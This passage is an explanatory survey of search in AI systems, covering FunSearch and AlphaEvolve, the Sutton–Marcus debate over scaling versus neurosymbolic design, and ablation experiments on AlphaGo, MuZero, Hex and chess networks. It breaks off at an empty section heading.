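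### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch looks for programs, and its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is made of points with *n* coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. No three of its points lie on a line, even one that wraps around the edges of the grid. Equivalently, no three different points in the set add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate.

With *n* = 2 there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3). Each of the other four points would also complete a line, and no cap set in two dimensions has more than four points. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for each *n*, and they have exact answers only up to *n* = 6. For *n* = 8, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around 3<sup>1,600</sup>, far too many to check.

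FunSearch works from a program skeleton that builds a cap set greedily, starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch may change only the function that assigns the priorities, which initially gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, it then selects exactly the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, a cap set of 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 points in eight dimensions.

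In each round of the loop, FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions from its database and puts them in a prompt, the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1. It then adds the header of version 2 with an empty body, which the language model fills in. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set. The rest go into the database with their scores for use in later prompts.

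FunSearch divides its database into separate populations, called islands, to prevent one early success from taking over the whole search. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and FunSearch adds the new function to that island. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best scores are lowest and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups together programs that have identical scores on all the test inputs. It chooses group *i* with probability

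*P<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the group's score and *T* is a number called the temperature. A group that scores *T* points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The temperature falls as the island fills up, so the choice becomes more and more concentrated on the best groups, and from time to time it resets. Inside the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

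A typical experiment ran 15 copies of the language model and 150 evaluators, and getting the results took about a million samples. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the language model used little information about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. If that's right, most of the progress came from selecting and recombining small improvements.

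A program can be much shorter than the object it builds, and people can learn from reading the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch on a related problem, finding a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with *n*. The first run raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the winning function treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far from the known upper bound of 2.756. Most of the gain came after the researchers had read the code, so it is hard to credit the network and the search alone.

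The same loop produced a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated data with 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The standard "best fit" rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 3.79% more. FunSearch's rule chooses that bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill.

### AlphaEvolve: from one function to whole files

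AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's loop and relaxes most of its restrictions. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed an evaluator that finished within about 20 minutes on one processor. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve can work on files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and each evaluation can run for hours on many machines. It needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions.

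The user marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies an evaluator. The language model usually proposes edits instead of rewriting the file. Each edit quotes a passage of the current program exactly and gives its replacement, and one reply can contain several edits. The prompt can include earlier programs with their scores, the results of running them, and background such as equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve can also have the model write instructions for its own prompts, which evolve in a separate database.

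AlphaEvolve uses two language models to propose programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces many suggestions, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but more capable and occasionally produces better ones. AlphaEvolve runs new programs on easy tests first, and only those that do well go on to tests that need more computation.

AlphaEvolve can optimise several scores at once. Google DeepMind found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one score, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. The database also encourages variety by combining islands with a method called MAP-Elites. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to software that computes on encrypted data, these methods balance a program's score against variety in features such as length and complexity.

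### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

The standard method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, which include the real numbers.

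An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers also existed, but they did not work when applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method does, and each repetition saves about 2% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of repetition would save about 12%.

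AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods. Google DeepMind gave it a simple version that used gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the program, including adding random noise to help it explore and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the method towards multiples of one half. The evaluator then rounded these numbers to make sure that the method was exact. It scored each program on the fewest multiplications it achieved and on how many of its random starts achieved them, so a program could earn a better score long before any program reached 48.

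This approach improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in other areas of mathematics, where it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

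### Uses inside Google

Google's data centres assign computing jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory can't use its spare processors. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory, the rule gives the machine a score of

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

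The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, which helps machines score higher if the job would use the same fraction of both resources. A machine with *c* = *m* = 0.2 scores −2.4, and one with *c* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.4 scores −4.75. Google developed the rule on a simulator of its data centres, tested it on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and then installed it in all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind reports that the rule had been running for over a year by May 2025.

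AlphaEvolve's other uses are in AI hardware and software. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It sped up FlashAttention, code at the core of many language models, by 32% in one configuration, and the steps before and after it by 15%. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming TPU, but this is the weakest example because Google DeepMind acknowledges that other design software independently found the same improvement.

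Finding the data-centre rule required a language model, but the rule itself contains no neural network. Google DeepMind preferred it to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers can read, predict and debug a few lines of code.

Researchers outside Google had no access to AlphaEvolve at its launch, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Google has since made it a cloud product, described in Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* names several similar open-source systems.

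### How the searches compare

| System | What it searches | Do the network's weights change during the search? | What the checker returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero | Sequences of moves | No; they change in training, between searches | Win, draw or loss (game points for MuZero on Atari) |
| AlphaProof | Sequences of tactics | Only with test-time reinforcement learning | Yes or no |
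| FunSearch | Versions of one function | No | A graded score |
| AlphaEvolve | Versions of a whole program | No | One or more graded scores |

The game systems and AlphaProof store what they learn in the network, which trains on the results of their searches. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve store it in the database of programs, and the language model receives it only as text in a prompt. A FunSearch run therefore doesn't make its language model any better at finding cap sets.

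Much of the remaining difference between these systems comes from how attempts are scored. A nearly finished proof gets no credit in Lean, and the rules of Go determine a winner only at the end of the game. AlphaProof and the game systems therefore use a learned value estimate to compare unfinished attempts during the search. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have no value network because every candidate is a complete program, which they can score by running it.

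Search guided by a graded score suits finding cap sets, where 500 points are better than 490, but not proving theorems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope in 2023 because they saw no way to provide a sufficiently informative score. When Tsoukalas and colleagues applied an evolutionary loop to Lean proofs in 2026, they had language models rank the unfinished proofs to provide such a score.

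## Two readings of these designs: the bitter lesson and neurosymbolic AI

Advocates of scaling and of neurosymbolic AI both cite AlphaGo and its successors as evidence. Scaling advocates usually quote Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and neurosymbolic advocates quote Gary Marcus. Both men argue from the systems' designs and the history of AI. Neither ran experiments on these systems, so their arguments depend on whether their descriptions are accurate and their inferences sound.

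### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because the price of computation falls exponentially. But it falls too slowly to matter within a typical research project, so researchers plan as if computation were fixed, and the obvious way to improve a program is then to put in what they know. According to Sutton, this always helps at first, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead.

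Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. His first example is the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on search and used little learning. In Go, he credits both large-scale search and a value function learned from self-play. Popular versions of the bitter lesson often leave search out. Scientific American, for example, describes the winning chess programs as having been "fed lots of game data".

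The chess example is also weaker than Sutton suggests. The writer Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the 1997 program, examined about 200 million positions per second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge of chess. One feature, about rooks behind a pawn that might capture something, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid and guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost to it badly in 1997. He also mentions problems that Sutton leaves out, such as factoring large integers, where human ideas have contributed far more than faster hardware.

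Language models are an awkward case for the lesson because they use enormous amounts of computation to learn from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models scale with computation, up to the limits of the internet's text, but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he would count as another instance of the lesson. He thinks language models are the wrong place to start, although people often quote him in support of making them ever larger. Marcus agrees that scaling them will not be enough.

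### Marcus's argument from built-in structure

Marcus set out his 2018 argument with the formula cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), where *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, which would mean setting *r* and *k* to zero and *a* close to zero. Marcus objected that none of the three was zero. He pointed to the tree search, the rules, the use of the board's symmetries and convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector everywhere on the board.

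This description is accurate, and it shows that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. Marcus also claims that the built-in structure partly explains the success, but this claim has less support. He compares AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, without rules or tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go and didn't report the failure, but he has no evidence of this. The two systems also differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Marcus calls this the weaker part of his argument.

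His two remarks about tree search are hard to reconcile. He takes DeepMind's reliance on it as further evidence that minds need built-in machinery for representing trees, a view he shares with the linguist Noam Chomsky. But he also thinks people probably learn to analyse game trees by combining more basic abilities. If so, perhaps a network can learn to do it too.

Marcus most wants to build in things more basic than tree search. His list of ten candidates includes objects, sets, places, causality and the weighing of costs and benefits. Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who debated him in 2017, replied that none of the ten needed to be innate. Sutton's essay lists space, objects and symmetries among the things that programmers should *not* build in, so he and Marcus do disagree here. AlphaZero offers little evidence about who is right. Convolution gives its network one item on Marcus's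 list (recognising a pattern wherever it appears), but its designers didn't give it a concept of causality, and Go doesn't require one.

Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, extended the argument to theorem proving. He wrote that language models make things up and cannot check their own work, so we must either abandon them or use them as parts of larger systems that can check it. AlphaProof is such a system, because Lean checks its proofs. Marcus concluded that there is no path to artificial general intelligence without neurosymbolic AI.

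That conclusion goes well beyond the example, since AlphaProof shows that one combination works but not that other approaches would fail. Abandoning language models and embedding them are also not the only options, because training could teach a network to check its own work. Marcus has a better case against LeCun, who had called logical reasoning incompatible with gradient training because logic is discrete. AlphaProof doesn't need a gradient through Lean, only the results of Lean's proof checks, which determine which proofs it trains on.

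### What counts as neurosymbolic

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into types in a 2020 lecture, *The Third AI Summer*. He classed AlphaGo as a symbolic system that calls a neural network, because the tree search is in control. In another type, the network is in control and calls a symbolic tool, as when a language model uses a calculator. The taxonomy records which part calls the other, not how much each contributes.

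In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church" that includes AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and language models that use code interpreters. They also consider AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, to be in the spirit of the approach because geometric constraints shaped its design. They leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a dedicated logic solver. Their central claim is that neurosymbolic methods are "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient, which is more cautious than Marcus's claim in 2024.

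Others in the field want a narrower definition. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) defines it as a cycle in which researchers extract symbolic rules from a trained network, reason with them and put the results back into the network. He doesn't count a language model as neurosymbolic just because its inputs and outputs are words, but he does once someone runs the code it writes. AlphaZero completes only half of this cycle, because nothing extracts rules from its network.

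MCTS fits both Sutton's and Marcus's descriptions of what works. It applies written rules to explicit positions and moves, and the Computer History Museum lists search among the fundamental methods of classical, "symbolic" AI. It also contains no strategic knowledge of any game and improves with more computation, which is what Sutton means by a general method. In the Patel interview, Sutton contrasted search and learning with symbolic methods, because by "symbolic" he means methods filled with human knowledge, while Marcus means methods that manipulate explicit symbols. Both can be right about MCTS, so its use in AlphaGo isn't evidence for one view over the other.

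### Chollet's case for guided program search

François Chollet makes a more specific proposal for solving ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles he created. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), Chollet argued that language models fail on unfamiliar problems, even simple ones, because they retrieve and apply memorised programs. He proposed solving each puzzle by searching for a new program built from a fixed set of basic operations.

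Such a search needs very few examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In a hypothetical language with 50 operations, there are 50<sup>8</sup>, or about 39 trillion, possible eight-step programs. If a network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 would remain. The network would be doing the same job as a policy network in Go.

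Less guided search had already done fairly well. One entrant, Ryan Greenblatt, had the language model GPT-4o write about 2,000 programs per puzzle, tested them on the examples and scored 43%. Mike Knoop, Chollet's co-author, estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, and he didn't consider that intelligence.

Two months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on a partly private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches through moves. He called the result a clear confirmation of guided search over programs.

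It could not confirm that without evidence of how o3 worked. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, described o3's predecessor as "just an LLM trained with RL" and said o3 came from scaling up the same reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes both him and Google DeepMind's Denny Zhou, who preferred having a model generate its reasoning word by word to relying on MCTS. If McAleese's description is complete, o3 is evidence that training can replace a hand-written search, at least on these puzzles.

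Chollet acknowledged that o3 differed from his proposal in two ways. Its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, which can't be run and checked directly, and he believed it had needed human-labelled examples of reasoning. These concessions are important because exact checking was a large part of the case for symbolic programs.

### Four claims

Much of the argument runs together four claims that can be true or false separately.

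| Claim | Sutton | Marcus | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete search helps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-written search is necessary | Thinks general methods like search are worth building in, but doesn't call hand-written search necessary | Yes for hard board games; for general intelligence, he wants symbolic machinery of some kind | Yes in October 2024; after o3, accepted search in ordinary language |
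| Domain knowledge is necessary | No; it helps at first and later gets in the way | Yes, including broad concepts such as objects and causes | Basic concepts such as counting and geometry |
| General methods overtake specialised ones as computation grows | Yes, judging by 70 years of AI research | Doubts it for general intelligence | Denies that scaling current models is enough |

The first claim is compatible with all the others, and almost everyone in this debate accepts it, although Zhou would dispute it for language models. The second implies the first, since a search that didn't help couldn't be necessary. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network might learn to search.

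The second and fourth claims are also compatible. Someone could think that every strong system will need a hand-written search and that the winning search will be a general one like MCTS. MuZero, which combines a hand-written search with a learned model, fits both claims.

The third and fourth claims conflict only if "necessary" means necessary forever. Suppose a specialised program starts 500 Elo points ahead of a general one, and each doubling of computation adds 50 points to the specialised program and 100 to the general one. The general program catches up after ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the computation. Knoop estimates that the cost of computation falls by a factor of 100 per decade, so at a fixed budget this would take about 15 years. Until then, every fair comparison at that budget would favour the specialised program, and its designers would be right to build in what they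 know.

This is why Nielsen objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's essay. The word gives no date, so a researcher can't use it to predict which approach will be better over the next five or ten years. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and needn't hold for the next.

### Whether either side could claim any result

Sutton's treatment of language models is open to the objection that no result could count against his view. He could say that computation has won whether language models stay ahead or systems that learn from experience replace them. His view would be hard to reconcile with a method that depends on built-in human knowledge and keeps its lead while computation grows a thousandfold. But without a deadline, a defender can always ask for more time.

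The claim that neurosymbolic AI is necessary is hard to test, because only a very capable system with no symbolic parts could refute it, and few developers have a reason to build one. Code interpreters are cheap and useful, so companies will add them to their models even if the models could manage without them. Under Belle and Marcus's broad definition, nearly every leading agent then counts as a hybrid. ARC Prize's *Stephen Wolfram*, a speaker page for an October 2026 summit, already describes frontier systems as increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic. When almost all systems are hybrids, the success of a hybrid is weak evidence for either side.

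The term "refinement loop" has a similar problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies such loops, in which a program improves step by step in response to feedback, as the theme of the 2025 contest. Its examples include both evolutionary program search, which is AlphaEvolve's method, and the gradient training of small networks with 7 million weights. The term is therefore too broad to show which method is responsible for progress.

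Both sides would expect some of the results that look decisive. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a test on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of pieces one at a time. With three pieces, a system with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of trials, against 34% for the best end-to-end robot model. With four pieces, which it hadn't seen in training, the system succeeded in 78% of trials, and the end-to-end models failed every time. But as Marcus acknowledges, the researchers had built the hybrid specifically for this task. Sutton says that building in knowledge helps in the short term, so he would have expected the hybrid to win too.

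### Predictions that differ

A better test is to remove some hand-written structure, keep total computation equal, and repeat the comparison at several compute budgets. If Sutton is right, the loss from removing *domain knowledge* should shrink as the budget grows. If the knowledge is necessary, the loss should remain, especially on problems unlike those in training. A test at one budget can't distinguish between these views, as the Elo example shows.

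If removing the search caused a large drop in performance, that would support the claim that search helps, which Sutton and Marcus both accept. To test whether hand-written search is necessary, experimenters would have to give the network the computation that the search had used, by making the network larger, training it for longer or letting it reason for longer before it answers. That computation would have to include the search done during training, which took up most of AlphaZero's chips.

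Marcus made some predictions of this kind in 2018, and MuZero tested two of them a year later. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to match its results if it removed more human knowledge. MuZero's search did not use the game's rules, and it still matched AlphaZero. He also expected that a system for both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than systems for either kind alone had used. MuZero handled both with AlphaZero's type of search and less knowledge of the rules. Marcus also predicted that without convolution or an equivalent, DeepMind's systems would perform worse or take longer to train. MuZero doesn't test this, because it kept convolution.

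These results are evidence against Marcus's claim that such systems need built-in rules, but not against his claim that they need search, which MuZero kept. They also cover only games. Marcus predicts more broadly that the list of built-in parts will grow as systems move further from games, with different machinery for language, physical scenes and social life. Sutton's view implies that general methods will take over those areas too.

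The two views therefore differ on what should happen to the engineered share of a system as models improve. One crude measure of this share is the number of hand-written parts. *How the Artificial-Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games* reports that David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, once listed more than fifty parts in Stockfish, while AlphaZero had two, a network and a tree search. But this number can mislead, because a rule about trapped bishops and a general search algorithm each count as one part. AlphaEvolve's loop has more parts than FunSearch's, although almost none of them are specific to one problem. Sutton predicts only that the domain-specific parts will shrink.

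The main domain-specific part of AlphaEvolve is the evaluator. Sutton could reply that an evaluator only states the goal, and he thinks every learner needs a goal. But the experts who spent months finding constraints and rewards for AlphaEvolve were also adding knowledge of their field.

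## Experiments that remove or resize search in game-playing systems

Researchers have tested what search contributes to game-playing systems by switching it off, shrinking it, or confining it to training, and measuring the effect in Elo points or game scores. The results are hard to interpret because most of the networks in these experiments learned from search, even when they later played without it.

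### AlphaGo with parts missing

For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues held a tournament between versions of AlphaGo that lacked one or two of the policy network, the value network and the rollouts. Each version had five seconds per move on the same hardware.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Tree search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,416 |
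| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1,457 |

Every version of AlphaGo with at least two of the three parts rated above the strongest rival program, Crazy Stone (1,929), and every version with only one rated below it. The policy network playing without search was about as strong as a tree search that used only rollouts. The versions marked "No" in the first column still got move probabilities from a much simpler policy based on patterns of stones. Having no policy at all would probably have lowered the rating more.

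The Elo ratings need some caution because they can be wrong about particular pairings. They predict that the version with a value network and rollouts (2,077) should score 96% against the policy network without search (1,517), but it scored 52% when the two played, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 67%. Elo uses a single number for a player's strength against every opponent. That seems to fail here, perhaps because programs with and without search make different kinds of mistakes.

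Silver and colleagues also varied the size of the search, this time with two seconds per move. Going from one search thread to two added 190 rating points, and going from 16 to 32 added 89. Spreading the search over many machines, with 176 graphics processors instead of 8, brought the rating to 3,140. Using 280 processors added only 28 more points.

In the same paper, Silver and colleagues tested a policy network that used no tree search in either training or play. They had trained it on human games and then improved it through self-play. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move and played at the level of a good amateur. The network's training still drew on human lookahead, because the people whose games it learned from had thought ahead when choosing their moves.

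### AlphaGo Zero's network alone

Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero and its network alone gives the network an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>2130/400</sup>) ≈ 0.0000047

or about one win in 200,000 games. Nobody played anything like that many games. The rating program inferred the gap from a chain of matches between programs of intermediate strength, and the chain has a weak link. No program in Silver and colleagues' tournament rated between AlphaGo Lee, at 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, at 4,858. Across a gap that wide the weaker program should win about one game in 600, so a couple of upsets more or fewer could move the estimate by a lot. An error of 200 points would change the odds by a factor of three. It's safe to say that the network alone would almost never beat the full program, but not how rarely.

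The comparison is also uneven because the full program had five seconds of computation for each move, while the network ran once per move. It would be fairer to ask how much better the network would have to be to make up for losing the search, and what resources that would take.

### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) answered that question for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Jones then rated the snapshots by playing them against each other. The boards stopped at 9×9 because the existing program MoHex plays perfectly up to that size, which gives the rating scale a known maximum.

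On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the size of the search that the snapshots used in play from 1 node to 512. With ten times as much training compute, an agent could reach the same rating with about 15 times less search. This held down to a single node, where the network plays without search. At that rate, an agent that searches 64 nodes per move could play equally well without search if it had about 34 times as much training compute.

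We can use an exchange rate like this to work out how to reach a given strength with the least compute. It doesn't settle whether learning or search matters more, and it makes that question look badly posed. Removing a 64-node search from a Hex agent lowers its rating, but training the network 34 times as much restores it. The size of the drop therefore depends on the training budget, and someone could make search look essential or useless by choosing that budget.

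Training uses compute once, while search uses it on every move, so more of the compute should go to training if an agent will play millions of games. Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised by how easily one replaced the other. Jones suggests that search during play only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might come up.

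Jones's networks learned from self-play games in which every move followed a 64-node search, so much of the "training compute" was spent on search. The results therefore don't compare learning against search, and an advocate of hand-written search could fairly say that Jones only moved the search into training.

Hex on a small board is also easy for a computer. Jones's program reached perfect play on 9×9 in under three hours on one graphics card. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similarly regular scaling in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, and compared AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with its curve for the best network size. Both were well below the curve. If the same law held for Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better for the same training time. But the paper warns that the law may not hold, because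 those games are so much bigger. A larger network also takes longer to run, so a program playing on a clock would have time for fewer search visits.

### Where MuZero benefits from search

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose moves during training (which determines what situations the network learns about), and to choose moves when the trained program plays. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020).

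The experiments covered eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Search supplies training targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves in the test | Median score |
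|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step ahead only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Using search throughout training nearly doubled MuZero's median score, and using it at test time as well added less than ten points. By the end of training, the network had already learned most of what MuZero gained from search.

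The clear exceptions were 9×9 Go and Acrobot (swinging a jointed pendulum upright), where search during the test made a large difference. Go was also the only task in which it mattered whether the search balanced exploration and exploitation deep in the tree. In the others, the program could do this for the first move only and sample later moves from its policy network. Even for two of the hard tasks, Sokoban and Go, training with a search that looked only two steps ahead gave reasonable results, though deeper trees did better.

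More search could also hurt performance. Hamrick and colleagues trained their agents with 10 to 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. When they gave the trained agents 625 simulations in every task except Go, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the learned model add up over long imagined sequences. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator helped by only about two points. Replacing the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn without guidance from the policy network, worked very badly even with the real simulator. Breadth-first search often reached moves that the policy network rarely chose, and the value network was unreliable on those moves.

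The results from Hamrick and colleagues suggest that a single ablation at test time, like the one on AlphaGo Zero, can miss a large part of what search contributed. They don't show that AlphaGo Zero could have dispensed with search during play, because the tasks were mostly easier than full-size Go, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require much reasoning.

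### Chess networks that play without search

Chess offers the best evidence on how far a network can go without a search at the board. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted value. (Strictly speaking, this is a hand-written search one move deep. "Searchless" in this literature means that there is no tree.)

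The network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. It couldn't have memorised its moves, because almost every new game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues describe the network's rating of 2,895 as grandmaster level, but it rated only 2,299 against other programs on the same site. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments. Slow games would favour humans, who can use the extra time to calculate, while a network that runs once per move can't. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, point out that the program also used Stockfish to choose between its top five moves when all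 of them had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. Otherwise it tended to play aimlessly in won positions.

A more serious objection is that Stockfish had already done the searching. Each label in the training data came from a Stockfish search, and producing them all would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The network learned to approximate the results of those searches. Its success shows that a fixed amount of computation can reproduce much of what a search finds, in positions the search never examined, but not that a network could become this strong without a search to learn from. The network still played less well than Stockfish, which rated 2,711 in Ruoss and colleagues' own tournament, about 400 points higher.

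The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that volunteers maintain.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Tree search was worth several hundred points to both programs. But Leela's value network, looking only one move ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with a 400-simulation search. Better networks had therefore made up for nearly all of that search between 2017 and 2024. Jones found the same pattern in Hex, although this comparison did not control for training budgets.

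### Search outside a language model, and inside it

Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of adding search to a network of this kind. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on text descriptions of chess and three other games. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated value for each. It learned to make these estimates from game engines such as Stockfish. It can also predict the position that follows a move.

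Schultz and colleagues call their first approach external search. A hand-written MCTS program calls the model at each node. The model replaces both the game's rules and the value network, so the search needs no chess program to determine which moves are legal. If the model's output is garbled, the search gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it. They report grandmaster-level chess with about 100 to 1,000 simulations per move.

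In the second approach, internal search, the model carries out the search itself, without an outside program controlling it. Schultz and colleagues wrote out small search trees as text, up to three moves deep and five moves wide, and trained the model to produce such trees before naming its move. In one example, the model initially rated a move to d6 highest, but after writing out a tree with three candidate moves, it found the only winning move, a capture on g6. The model played better when prompted for larger trees.

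Both approaches improved considerably on the model alone. So a network with a lot of search already distilled into it still gained from searching during play, and the search didn't have to be a separate program. Internal search makes it hard to separate the learned part of a system from the hand-written part, because the network carries out every step itself but learned to follow a procedure that people designed.

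### Leela's current networks

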